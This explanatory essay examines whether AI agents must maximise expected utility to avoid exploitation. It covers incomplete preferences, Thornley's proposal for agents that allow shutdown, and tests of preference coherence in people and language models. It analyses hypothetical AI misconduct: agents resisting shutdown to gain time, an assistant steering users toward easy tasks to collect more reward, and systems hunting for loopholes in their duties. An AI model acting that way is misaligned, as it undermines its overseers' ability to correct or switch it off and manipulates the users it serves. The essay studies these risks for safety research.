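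For example, the owner of the egg sometimes picks the egg over the album and sometimes the album over the egg. Their choice between the egg plus $1 and the album also varies, but they always pick the egg plus $1 over the egg alone. No utility function fits this pattern, because the first two habits would require the egg, the album and the egg plus $1 to have the same utility, and the third would require the egg plus $1 to have more than the egg. With the rule, the owner can still avoid every sure loss in the dealer's offers.

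Another participant argued that an agent with one gap is barely different from an expected-utility maximiser. Thornley agreed but said that an agent could have any number of gaps, and that one with many might behave quite differently.

A related worry, which Petersen calls the trammelling concern, is that the rule might gradually close the gaps. Once the owner has swapped the egg for the album, they will refuse to swap back at a cost, just as if they had preferred the album all along. After enough trades, they might act like someone with complete preferences.

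He argues that it doesn't arise when the agent knows what choices it may face, because the agent is then only carrying out one of several plans that were all acceptable at the start. He compares the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water. For agents that haven't thought of all the choices they may face, he proves that, in cases without chance events, no gaps close unless new options appear. If they do, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how far the process can go.

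The AI researcher John Wentworth objected that an agent that picks a plan at the start and then acts as though its preferences were complete may actively stop people from changing the plan. He argued that it is little comfort that the agent could have picked another one. Petersen agreed that the rule alone wouldn't make an agent safe to switch off. He said that the rule's purpose in Thornley's proposal is to preserve the gaps in the agent's preferences, and that safety also requires other conditions.

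### Why gaps matter for switching off AI

Thornley wants to build agents that don't resist shutdown, and he began with a theorem about why they might. Thorstad (2026) explains the theorem in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Suppose an agent can affect how likely someone is to press its shutdown button, and cares only about what happens as a result. Under some fairly standard conditions, the agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

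An agent with complete preferences would have to be exactly indifferent to avoid doing either. That indifference is fragile, because one more paperclip on either side would give the agent a preference. A gap in its preferences can survive small improvements like this. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* therefore proposes training agents to have no preference between any two futures in which they are shut down after different lengths of time. They could still have preferences between futures of the same length, so they would have reason to work well while running.

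Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, responds to the worry that an agent like this might choose at random between allowing shutdown and resisting it. He replies that whatever a competent agent does, it will give some probability to every possible time of shutdown, so resisting only makes some times more likely than others. He then argues that the agent won't give up anything to make such a change. Similarly, if a wheel at an ice cream shop picked your flavour and you had no preference between the flavours, you wouldn't bribe the server to bias the wheel.

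His main example is an agent that wants paperclips. Resisting shutdown costs it one paperclip but probably gives it another time step.

| | Shut down after one step | Shut down after two steps | Average paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised its expected number of paperclips would resist shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip at every length, and it has no preference between different lengths, so it allows shutdown.

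Thornley uses his rule about options turned down earlier to answer one kind of sure-loss argument, the money pumps for Completeness, but he uses another kind, Dutch books, to argue that competent agents will have sensible credences. He says that an agent that gave zero probability to being shut down at some time might bet everything it has against that shutdown for no possible gain. This takes only one bet, so it doesn't need the package principle. He also cites a Dutch book argument for the standard way of updating credences, which does need the principle because it combines several bets. He doesn't rely on that argument alone, since he also cites arguments based on the accuracy of credences.

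Thorstad objects that agents like this would perform badly. In this view, they reason like someone who refuses to pay taxes because they will be better off with the money whether or not they go to jail, which ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley discusses a similar case and replies that the comparison fails because the tax dodger prefers to stay out of jail, while Thornley's agent has no preference for a longer run. The agent therefore isn't making a mistake by its own standards.

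This answers the charge of irrationality but not the complaint about performance. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley, Roman, Ziakas and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method for training such agents and tested it in small grid worlds where agents collect coins. Thorstad describes a grid in which an agent can press a button to get more time and so reach more coins. An ordinary agent presses it, but an agent trained to be neutral about time presses it only sometimes, however many coins it misses. Outside the grid, the same neutrality would stop an agent from paying for a repair whose only benefit was a longer working life, even if its owners wanted the repair.

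Thorstad also doubts that the gaps are necessary. The theorem assumes that an agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it interfered with the button. An agent that respected people's wishes might care a great deal about having resisted a request to shut down. This is in effect the fine-grained approach again, with the agent's history forming part of the outcome. Gustafsson thought it irrational to care about an old plan for its own sake, but it is much easier to see why an agent should care about having defied a request. Thornley expects it to be hard to train an agent to care about this reliably.

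## Must advanced AI agents maximise expected utility to avoid exploitation?

The owner of the egg can avoid every sure loss in the dealer's offers, even though no utility function fits the owner's choices. But the first premise of the argument about AI is that any agent that doesn't act as an expected-utility maximiser is exploitable.

AI researchers have often treated the claim about exploitability as settled mathematics. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro attributed it to "the remarkable expected utility theorem". In his Arbital introduction to the subject, Yudkowsky describes a large family of "coherence theorems" that all support the same conclusion, and adds that he doesn't know even 5% of the variants. Thornley reviewed the theorems people usually cite and concluded that none proves the claim.

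### What the theorems prove

| Theorem | What it proves | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | An agent's preferences fit expected utility exactly when they satisfy the four axioms | It doesn't mention losses |
| Savage | A similar result that also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | It doesn't mention losses |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain conditions behave like probabilities | It doesn't mention losses or preferences |
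| Dutch book theorem | If credences break the rules of probability, some set of bets loses money for certain | It concerns credences, not preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids being worse than another exactly when it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

The Dutch book theorem does involve a sure loss, but even with the package principle it would only show that an agent should have coherent credences. The candidate in the dean's office could have perfect credences and still have cyclic preferences.

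The complete class theorem comes closest to the result the argument requires. Suppose an agent must choose a policy before it knows whether a market will rise or fall. Policy A has a utility of 10 if the market rises and 0 if it falls, policy B has the reverse, and policy C has a utility of 4 either way. Choosing C is a mistake, because tossing a coin between A and B has an expected utility of 5 whatever the market does. C also never maximises expected utility, whatever the probability of a rise, because A has an expected utility of at least 5 if a rise is at least 50% likely, and B has an expected utility of more than 5 if it isn't. If C had a utility of 6 either way, no other policy would be better in both cases, and C would be the best choice for an agent that thought a rise was 50% likely.

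The theorem therefore links avoidable losses directly to expected utility, but using it requires giving every outcome a number on a single scale. The owner of the egg can't do this for the egg and the album, so the theorem doesn't apply to the owner.

Thornley traces the claim about exploitability to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro tried to derive expected utility theory from a lack of vulnerabilities, without assuming the axioms. Thornley thinks the derivation overlooks Completeness and Continuity. Overlooking Completeness makes it easy to confuse transitive preferences with preferences that merely don't run in a circle. The coffee drinker, who can taste a difference of two lumps of sugar but not of one, violates Transitivity even though they have no circle of options in which they prefer each to the next.

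Gustafsson has since published money pumps for three of the axioms. Thornley replies that they aren't theorems about all agents, because they rely on assumptions that an agent might not satisfy, such as decision-tree separability. Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms also assume Completeness, so an agent with preferential gaps may escape those too. This doesn't help the candidate, because they have a definite preference between each pair of contracts, and the Upfront Money Pump requires nothing more of their preferences.

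### Two replies to Thornley

The AI researcher Rohin Shah, who had criticised coherence arguments himself, thought that Thornley was using the word "theorem" too narrowly. He offered a simple theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for moving from any situation to any other, and the price is negative if the agent would need compensation. Suppose also that the prices of any series of moves that ends where it began never add up to more than zero. Then if the agent would pay $30 to move from X to Y and $20 to move from Y to Z, it must demand at least $50 to move from Z back to X, because otherwise the three prices would add up to more than zero.

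Thornley accepted that this was a theorem but said it rules out only circular preferences. Shah agreed that the theorem assumes Completeness, since the agent has a price for every move, and said that anyone who summarises a theorem in English leaves out some of its conditions. By the end, they agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious error.

Shah's theorem also builds the package principle into its definition of a money pump. Under this definition, an agent is exploitable whenever its separate prices around a circle add up to more than zero, whether or not it would make all the moves. The candidate who looked ahead had such prices but escaped the dean's original scheme.

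Yudkowsky replied by combining the money pumps for Transitivity and Completeness with the complete class theorem. He declared that he had produced a coherence theorem and so refuted Thornley. Thornley answered that the pump for Transitivity rules out only cyclic preferences, and that agents with preferential gaps can avoid the pump for Completeness by following his rule. Whether that answer succeeds depends on separability, which none of the listed theorems establishes.

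### Paying to avoid a tiny risk

The philosopher Adam Bales, who has examined the AI argument in detail, finds a further gap at Continuity. Suppose Gustafsson's person, who won't accept any risk of death for a second candy bar, has a ticket that will almost certainly bring them two bars but carries a tiny risk of death. They prefer one bar for certain to the ticket, and they prefer two bars minus a penny to one bar. They will therefore pay a penny to remove the risk, whether it is 10%, 1% or one in a billion.

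The person hasn't lost anything for certain, because the penny bought them some safety, though their choice may look foolish. Bales calls this quasi-exploitation and doubts that advanced AI systems would have to avoid it. A system designed to reduce suffering might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and so pay a fixed amount to avoid any chance of it.

A fraudster could try to exploit such a system by promising an infinite benefit for £100. But the system would have to compare this offer with other ways of pursuing an infinite benefit, and since the fraudster might be lying, paying them probably wouldn't be the best one.

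We could drop Continuity from the argument, since versions of utility theory without it have existed since the 1950s. The conclusion would be weaker, because the remaining axioms allow more kinds of behaviour. Some researchers want AI systems to violate Continuity. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for systems that can have gaps in their preferences and treat some things as infinitely more important than others.

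### How much does an exploitable preference cost?

Even if every violation of the axioms made an agent exploitable, advanced AI systems might still violate them. Yudkowsky's taxi-ride argument counts against this, because it holds that almost any process that makes a system more capable will tend to remove such waste. *Math for AI safety* (2026) adds a reason specific to current methods, which is that developers mostly train AI agents by reinforcement learning. This gives the training an explicit objective by scoring an agent's actions with a numerical reward.

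Bales answers with an example from business. Three board members rank three sites for a factory.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

A three-member board that decides by majority vote can have circular preferences even if each member's preferences are transitive. This happens when two members prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Many companies let their boards vote this way despite fierce competition, so presumably the circular preferences rarely do much harm, or voting has advantages that outweigh it. A board might also refuse to reopen a decision, which would protect it from a money pump without making its preferences coherent.

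An agent that is exploitable in theory loses money only if it meets someone who knows its preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to trade. If its preferences about a rare mineral are circular, for example, only someone with access to that mineral can take advantage. Real exploiters also have easier methods, such as lying, using force, or trading on better knowledge of the stock market. An agent that satisfies all four axioms is just as vulnerable to these as anyone else, so Bales thinks the axioms offer less protection than they seem to.

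*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) uses a known result to measure how much an exploiter could gain. The largest sure loss per dollar at stake equals the smallest adjustment that would make the agent's credences coherent, where the size of an adjustment is the biggest change to any one credence. The agent that bet on the two horses had credences of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. Changing them to 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3 makes them coherent and moves each by about 0.067. This matches the agent's loss of $20 on three $100 tickets, or about 6.7 cents for each dollar at stake.

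The bettor needs all three tickets to make this profit, because any two of the agent's credences are consistent with each other. The paper shows that checking every group of claims up to some fixed size is computationally manageable. Checking all the claims together is much harder, and no known method is efficient in every case. The paper predicts that a language model trained to avoid books of a certain complexity will stay coherent on new examples up to that level, but not beyond it. Such a model could look coherent in every test that people had time to run and still have flaws elsewhere, much as Yudkowsky expects of advanced AI.

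*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) considers bets made at different times. Suppose a model's current probabilities differ from the ones it should expect to have, on average, after seeing new evidence. Let D be the largest such difference for any event. If the model can't lose more than it owns, a bettor can be certain of taking at most D/(1 + D) of its wealth. A difference of 10 percentage points would expose about 9% of its wealth, and one point about 1%. So a small inconsistency gives a system, or its developers, only a small reason to fix it. Even then, the model loses this much only if it accepts every contract it considers fair at the time of the offer.

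### What coherence costs

Making a system coherent also takes effort that could go into something more useful. Bales suggests, for example, that developers might do more to protect an AI system's money by teaching it about finance than by removing every inconsistency in its preferences.

Satisfying the axioms of expected utility theory may require a great deal of computation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Camara that agents can make choices that satisfy the axioms in a reasonable time for some simple kinds of utility function, but not for a large class of others. An agent with a difficult utility function can approximate the best choices and sometimes break the axioms, or it can obey the axioms strictly but may then do badly by its original utility function. A training process that rewards good results could therefore favour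 the agent that sometimes breaks the axioms.

*Math for AI safety* likewise considers unbounded computation a serious drawback of the classical picture, in which agents update their beliefs perfectly and compare an enormous number of possible futures. Bales points out that an agent can simplify the problem by using a less detailed model of the world, though it then misses details that may matter. It could also approximate expected utility, or act coherently only in the situations it is most likely to face.

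An AI system that designs its own successor has another reason for caution. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It could break the circle by building a successor that prefers A to C. But that successor would pay to swap C for A, even though the original system prefers C.

### Pressure towards coherence

Omohundro would reply that company boards are poor guides to a system that can search its own design for weaknesses and rewrite itself. He also thinks it would be hopeless to forbid a powerful system from modifying itself, because it might build other agents to do the forbidden computations or add a new layer of software on top of the old one.

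But Omohundro also expects these systems to be very careful about changing themselves, because a change that subtly altered their goals could make them behave badly, by their current standards, for the rest of their existence. A system with circular preferences can't remove the circle without changing at least one preference. Avoiding waste is a reason to make that change, but protecting its goals is a reason not to.

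Grace (2021) argues more modestly in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that incoherence creates incentives to become more coherent. The agent may want to stop wasting resources, its makers may want to fix it, and coherent rivals may outcompete it.

Grace doesn't claim to know how strong these incentives are. Humans still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, although well-designed computers have quickly learned to do other things that took evolution just as long. Markets may not always push agents towards maximising expected utility, either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite economic research on how competition can protect people whose preferences violate expected utility theory.

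Bales reaches a conclusion fairly close to Grace's. He thinks that development will probably push AI systems towards maximising expected utility, especially in common situations and where exploitation is a real danger. This is much better supported than the claim that advanced AI systems won't be exploitable at all, but it implies only that they will be closer to expected-utility maximisers than they would otherwise have been.

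### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

Suppose we knew that an AI system would act as an expected-utility maximiser. Shah argued in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that this alone would tell us nothing about what it would do. Take any agent, and let h be everything that has happened so far and a the action it might take next. Define its utility function as

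U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Any agent can be described as maximising utility if we use a utility function that assigns the highest possible utility to whatever it does at every step. This works for a robot that twitches on the floor forever and for one that always picks the option labelled "A", though neither seems to be pursuing a goal in any ordinary sense.

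It also works for the candidate in the dean's office. Suppose they want to hold C after the first swap, B after the second and A after the third, and care about this more than they care about $60. Then they get what they want, and the dean hasn't exploited them.

This creates a dilemma for the argument about AI. If outcomes can include the whole history of an agent's choices, every agent maximises expected utility, so the conclusion is true but rules out no behaviour. If outcomes include only things like contracts and money, the conclusion does rule out some behaviour, but an agent might violate it just because it cares about how outcomes come about, like the mother who wanted a fair toss for her treat.

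Shah thinks of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. With 10 possible outcomes, there are 45 pairs to compare. If the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, we can replace the 45 comparisons with one ranked list of 10 outcomes. There are infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes, but 10 utilities are still enough to describe the agent's preferences if it satisfies the axioms. The theorem doesn't restrict those 10 numbers. Shah argues that they are what matters for judging whether an AI system is dangerous, because they determine whether it would rather win at chess or take over the world.

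### Assumptions that make the conclusion informative

One solution is to assume that the agent cares about resources. In an example from Arbital, Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the apples for two oranges, then trades one orange for two apples and another for three. She ends up with five apples and one orange, so she has lost three apples for nothing. No consistent set of exchange rates fits her trades. They were a mistake if she wants as much of each fruit as possible, but we can't say that if she might simply enjoy trading.

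In many real cases, this assumption is easy to make. Another researcher told Shah that even a bacterium searching for food has limited resources and does better if it uses them efficiently. Shah agreed that the theorems are informative about a particular system once we know which resources matter to it. He objected to the abstract argument, which is supposed to work without that knowledge.

We could go further and assume that an agent cares only about the state of the world at a given moment. This would rule out Shah's twitching robot, whose utility function depends on its history. But it would also rule out an agent that wants to keep its promises, because whether a promise has been kept depends on the past.

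Another critic of Shah's argument pointed to how developers train AI. Reinforcement learning usually rewards results, so a system that went round in circles would score lower, and training would remove the habit along with any strange preference for it. This is a good reason to expect AI systems to care about results but, as someone replied, it relies on a premise about training that doesn't follow from the coherence theorems.

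Physical limits help as well. A table listing the right action for every possible history would be too large to fit in the universe, so any real system must use something simpler. Bales suggests that advanced AI systems might have fairly simple utility functions for this kind of reason. Researchers can also study the preferences of existing systems, as *Utility Engineering* (2025) does for language models. *Math for AI safety* says that a theory that could predict an agent's effective utility function from how it was trained would be an important advance. Without such a theory, or some other evidence about a system's preferences, we can predict little about its behaviour from knowing that it maximises expected utility.

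### Looking coherent from the outside

Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent but denies that this makes coherence irrelevant. An agent's actions may fit some utility function even when the preferences that produce them conflict, and those conflicts can still cause the agent to change.

In her example, an AI assistant agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that is the same except for added morning classes. Finally, it saves $1 a week by agreeing that the user will only go in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the extra classes.

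Suppose the assistant wants the user to have a good membership and more money, but has weighed these goals differently in each deal. It then has a reason, by its own standards, to correct itself, and doing so will change its behaviour. This is true even though an observer could say that the assistant wanted exactly this sequence of deals.

Grace guesses that such corrections usually make an agent better at pursuing something close to what it already wanted. For example, an agent that sometimes treats a red ball as worth 10 blue balls and sometimes 15 is more likely to settle on 12 than to develop an unrelated desire. Its efforts will also conflict less often, so it will pursue its goals more forcefully.

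This reply assumes that the agent has something like internal preferences, separate from its behaviour. Grace admits that it isn't obvious what these would be. A system without them would have no internal conflict to resolve, although its makers might still change it if it wasted their money. Her argument is about what is likely, so it doesn't contradict Shah's point that someone could build a capable system that wasn't goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* similarly calls Shah's argument technically sound but says that it overlooks an important connection between coherence and goals.

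### Valuing the whole bundle doesn't remove goals

Shah's dilemma also affects what we can conclude when an agent refuses to buy a bundle. The agent with $100 refused the pair of coin bets even though it was an expected-utility maximiser. An AI system that refuses bundles because it cares about its total wealth may be just as determined to get money as one that values each bet separately, and it may be harder to stop because it takes everything it owns into account.

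An agent can also violate expected utility theory and still be strongly goal-directed. The horse agent that values its portfolio in layers has incoherent credences, but it always prefers a portfolio that pays more in every case. If it needed money to achieve its aims, it would have the usual reasons to acquire more and to stop people from taking what it had. Omohundro's worries about the chess robot depend on its wanting to win and on resources helping it do so, not on whether its attitude to risk satisfies Independence.

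Adding things up can make a system more dangerous. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider an AI assistant that gets a reward R(s, c), which depends on the state of the world, s, and on the current context, c, such as the user's latest instruction. The designers hope that it will simply do whatever the user asks. But if it cares about its total reward over time, its utility function is

U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T).

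Suppose an AI assistant that adds up points across tasks can earn 10 points for an easy task and only 4 for a hard one that takes just as long. It would have a reason to persuade the user to ask for easy tasks. An assistant that only compared different ways of doing the current task would not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore explore systems whose preferences are complete within each context but not between contexts, following Thornley's approach to shutdown. If the idea works, these systems are safer because they don't add up rewards from different contexts, whereas an agent that escaped a Dutch book by valuing its whole portfolio would.

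### Irrational but stable

Gustafsson's objections to resolute choice concern what an agent has reason to do, so they don't show what a machine will do. A designer could write a program that chooses a plan and carries it out even when it would otherwise prefer another option. The program wouldn't need a reason to keep to its plan at the third offer.

The pressures that Grace describes might even favour such a program. A developer who compared bank balances after the Upfront Money Pump would choose the resolute candidate, which doesn't pay the $20. Resolute agents could do worse when their plans were based on mistaken predictions, so training might teach a system to keep some plans and abandon others. An AI system that thought about philosophy might also be persuaded by Gustafsson and stop choosing resolutely. But calling resolute choice irrational doesn't show that either change will happen.

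*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes deliberately building AI systems that don't maximise expected value. An absolutist AI would have duties, such as a duty not to kill, that no amount of other value could outweigh. It would first compare how seriously each option was expected to violate its duties, and would use expected value only to break ties. Since almost every action carries some tiny risk of killing someone, Barrington rounds the expected violations so that very small ones count as zero, which would allow the system to do ordinary things like driving to the supermarket.

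This rounding violates the sure-thing principle, which requires that if you should choose an option whatever the answer to some question, you should choose it before you know the answer. In Barrington's example, Ronnie is aiming a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded.

| | Chamber 1 is loaded (1%) | Another chamber is loaded (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ronnie pulls the trigger | He kills Amber | He frightens Amber |
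| He doesn't pull it | Many other people die | Nothing happens |

If Ronnie knew that chamber 1 was loaded, his duty not to kill would forbid him to pull the trigger. If he knew that it wasn't, he would have no reason to frighten Amber. But when he doesn't know, the 1% risk rounds to zero, and he should pull the trigger because he might save many people.

Ronnie seems vulnerable to a money pump like the one Elga and Gustafsson built for ambiguity aversion. If someone is about to tell him which chamber is loaded, he can foresee that either answer will stop him from pulling the trigger, so he should be willing to pay them to keep quiet. He could have saved the money by listening and pulling the trigger anyway.

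Barrington's general answer to such arguments is that an absolutist doesn't judge actions only by their outcomes. If Ronnie heard that chamber 1 was loaded, the cheaper plan would require him to kill Amber knowingly. By his standards, saving the money couldn't justify that. It is still odd that Ronnie would pay to avoid learning something that would make his action wrong.

### Would training remove the duties?

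Barrington also argues that training wouldn't turn an absolutist AI into an expected-value maximiser, because developers can reward something other than good outcomes. For example, a medical system might be able to prescribe a painkiller with a 50% chance of killing the patient. Developers would usually reward the system when the drug cured a headache and punish it severely when the patient died. Barrington would punish it for prescribing the drug even when the patient recovered, because the risk was too high, so the system would lose reward by abandoning its duties.

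Another design has two parts. The first searches for valuable actions, and the second blocks any that carry too great a risk of violating a duty. The first would learn not to propose actions that the second would block.

Both designs show that an objective based on rewards needn't produce a system whose choices depend only on outcomes. But we could describe the medical system as maximising its expected reward if we count the risks it takes as part of the outcome. Whether it is an exception to expected utility theory depends on how finely we describe outcomes, as we would expect from Shah's argument, though the description wouldn't change whether the system refused to prescribe the drug.

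These designs don't make the system harmless. Barrington acknowledges that the system would have an incentive to look for loopholes, so developers would have to specify its duties precisely and train it properly to follow them. One loophole concerns a moral version of the package principle. Suppose there are 100 buttons, one of which will kill someone, and nobody will learn which until the end of the day. Pressing any one button carries a 1% risk, which the system rounds to zero, so it may press that button. If it judges each button in isolation, it may press all 100, which is certain to kill someone.

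Barrington suggests making the rounding stricter as the system takes more risks. After pressing a few buttons, it would no longer treat another 1% risk as zero and would have to stop. To follow its duty, the system would have to track the risks it had already taken and judge each new one together with them.

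## Do people and current AI models judge bets jointly?

An agent that rejects the package principle avoids a sure loss only if it looks at the whole package. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people do this. Tests on AI models are newer, and most of them check only whether the models have consistent preferences and probabilities at all.

### Two choices on one page

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 150 students to imagine facing two decisions at the same time and to look at both before answering. The table shows the options and the share who chose each.

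| Decision | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: gain $240 for certain (84%) | B: 25% chance to gain $1,000, otherwise nothing (16%) |
| 2 | C: lose $750 for certain (13%) | D: 75% chance to lose $1,000, otherwise nothing (87%) |

The most popular combination was A and D, which 73% of the students chose. Only 3% chose B and C. But adding up the money shows that B and C is better:

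- A and D gives a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760.
- B and C gives a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750.

The chances are the same, and B and C together pay $10 more in both cases, so economists say this combination dominates A and D. When Tversky and Kahneman described the two combinations this way to another 86 students, all of them chose B and C.

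Kahneman and Tversky explain this result with prospect theory, their account of how people actually choose. People tend to be cautious when they stand to gain and to take risks when they stand to lose. A and D each fit this pattern, and most of the students apparently never added them together.

Choosing A and D resembles accepting a Dutch book in that each choice looks attractive and the combination doesn't. It is not quite a Dutch book, because the two gambles are separate and someone who picks A and D might, by luck, do better than someone who picks B and C. The students' answers to the combined question suggest that they would have refused A and D if they had seen them as a package. When they faced two decisions, they chose the option they liked in each, as though the package principle were true.

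### Who can make this mistake

Economists use the term "narrow bracketing" for judging each decision as if it were the only one. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009) showed in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* that it can harm almost anyone, including people whose choices don't fit prospect theory.

Suppose the agent with $100 and logarithmic utility brackets narrowly. It faces two decisions, each between a sure gain and a toss of a fair coin. The two tosses are independent.

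| Decision | Sure gain | Coin toss | Sure gain worth as much as the toss | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | Win $70 or lose $40 | $1.00 | Sure gain |
| 2 | $107 | Win $170 or win $60 | $107.85 | Coin toss |

Its choices together bring it $172 or $62, with equal chances. The opposite choices would have brought it $177 or $67.

The second coin toss is the first with $100 added to both results, so the risk is the same. In the first decision, the agent gives up $13 on average to avoid that risk. In the second, it could avoid the risk by giving up only $8, but it takes the gamble because it is less cautious about larger totals. It would have saved $5 by gambling in the first decision and avoiding the risk in the second.

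Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that a narrow bracketer will make a dominated choice in some pair of independent decisions unless it has constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that its caution doesn't change when a fixed sum is added to every result. When the bets can depend on the same event, only narrow bracketers that are risk-neutral about money always avoid such choices. An agent that mostly judges the combined result but gives a little weight to each decision separately can also be led into a dominated choice.

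They then repeated Tversky and Kahneman's experiment in a London laboratory, with the stakes cut to £2.40, £7.50 and £10. Of the 53 participants who made the two decisions for real money, 28% chose A and D. None of the 45 who saw the four combinations spelled out did so. When the stakes were hypothetical and a hundred times larger, 54% chose A and D.

In a survey of the US population, also with hypothetical stakes, 66% chose A and D when the decisions were separate and 6% when they were combined. In a second example, the share fell from 40% to 3%. In a third, it fell only from 50% to 29%, and Rabin and Weizsäcker have no good explanation for why so many people still chose the worse combination when they could see it.

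People made an estimated 89% of the decisions narrowly. This estimate assumes that everyone has the same utility function, so it is less reliable than the raw percentages. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) classified 67–78% of individuals in several experiments as narrow bracketers and 3–28% as broad ones. The share of broad bracketers varied with the task, and may be higher when a task feels like a problem to solve than a matter of taste.

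So people can use Schick's defence against the Dutch book, but most don't unless someone else adds up the bets for them. Tversky and Kahneman thought that in practical cases, such as choosing investments, people would need computational aids to combine their options. An AI system could easily do the sums, but it might not do them unprompted.

### Do language models have consistent preferences?

Researchers can ask language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which of two things they prefer. *Utility Engineering*, published in February 2025, asked 23 models about pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. It presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers.

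In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled groups of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the quarter expected from random answers. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the expected utility of its prizes. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility outcome a little over 60% of the time.

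These results fit the prediction that more capable systems will be more coherent. They are much weaker evidence about Completeness, because the models had to answer "A" or "B", and the owner of the Fabergé egg would also pick something if forced to. The researchers measured completeness by how firmly and consistently a model chose, which is only a rough substitute for it.

*Sparks of Rationality* (January 2026) tested models that reason before answering. It counted a violation of Completeness if a model said that it couldn't decide, or if its choice changed when the options swapped places. An indifferent model might do the same, so finding a preferential gap would also require slightly improving one option, as with the egg and the extra dollar. In its tests of Independence, the paper instructed the models to maximise money, so a good score would show that a model can follow that instruction,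 but not that its own preferences satisfy the axiom.

Pooling answers can also mislead. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested the usual assumption that a model has one ranking and that any inconsistency is random noise. They asked seven models to compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas about a runaway car, city populations and isotope half-lives.

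If a model answered from a single ranking with some noise, and usually picked X over Y and Y over Z, it should pick X over Z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models broke this rule too often for noise to explain, even when the researchers held the wording and option order fixed. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but would sacrifice the old woman before the athlete.

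Chawla and colleagues suggest that an AI model may act like the company board that voted on factory sites, where three consistent rankings produced a circular one. A statistical model with several rankings usually predicted the AI models' new choices at least as well as one with a single ranking. On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B's choices fitted one ranking, while GPT-OSS 20B's needed the equivalent of nearly four. Nobody has confirmed that such rankings exist inside the models. All seven were also fairly small models that anyone can download, so the strongest current systems may behave differently.

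The opposite error is possible too. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (November 2026), pooled answers formed a consistent ranking that matched none of the individual sets of choices. A user who gets one answer at a time deals with the individual choices, as would anyone trying to run a money pump.

Some cycles have little to do with preferences. DeepSeek-R1 14B was confused about a fact in Chawla and colleagues' population task, where its choices fitted a mixture of rankings that put Denver third in some and 41st in another. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5 when the models judged which of several answers to a question was best. These judgements of quality may also be wrong. People are inconsistent too, but *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) cites evidence that serious violations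 of Transitivity are rare in people once researchers allow for random variation.

### Do models calculate expected value?

The choice of A and D by Tversky and Kahneman's students depended on a particular attitude to risk, and some language models have shown a similar one. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (August 2025) tested five models in various scenarios and found that their attitudes to risk resembled the pattern prospect theory describes and varied with the wording of the scenarios.

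Newer models often calculate the expected value of a gamble. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models either a 50% chance of 20 tokens (an imaginary currency) or a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at about 7.6 tokens, and GPT-5.6 valued it at about 9.5. The expected value is 10, but the researchers count 9.5 as risk-neutral because the sure amounts rose one token at a time.

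Narrow bracketing does not harm a model that always maximises expected money, because the model gets the same answer whether it judges bets separately or together. Offered Tversky and Kahneman's choices, it would take B, worth $250 on average, over A, worth $240, so it would never end up with A and D.

The researchers also compared asking all eleven questions in one prompt with asking each in a separate prompt. Earlier OpenAI models were closer to risk-neutral when they saw the questions together. The format made no difference for GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, but it changed the gamble's value for Claude Opus 5 by about 1.5 tokens. The eleven questions are variants of one choice rather than bets to hold at the same time, so this comparison doesn't show whether a model adds up its risks.

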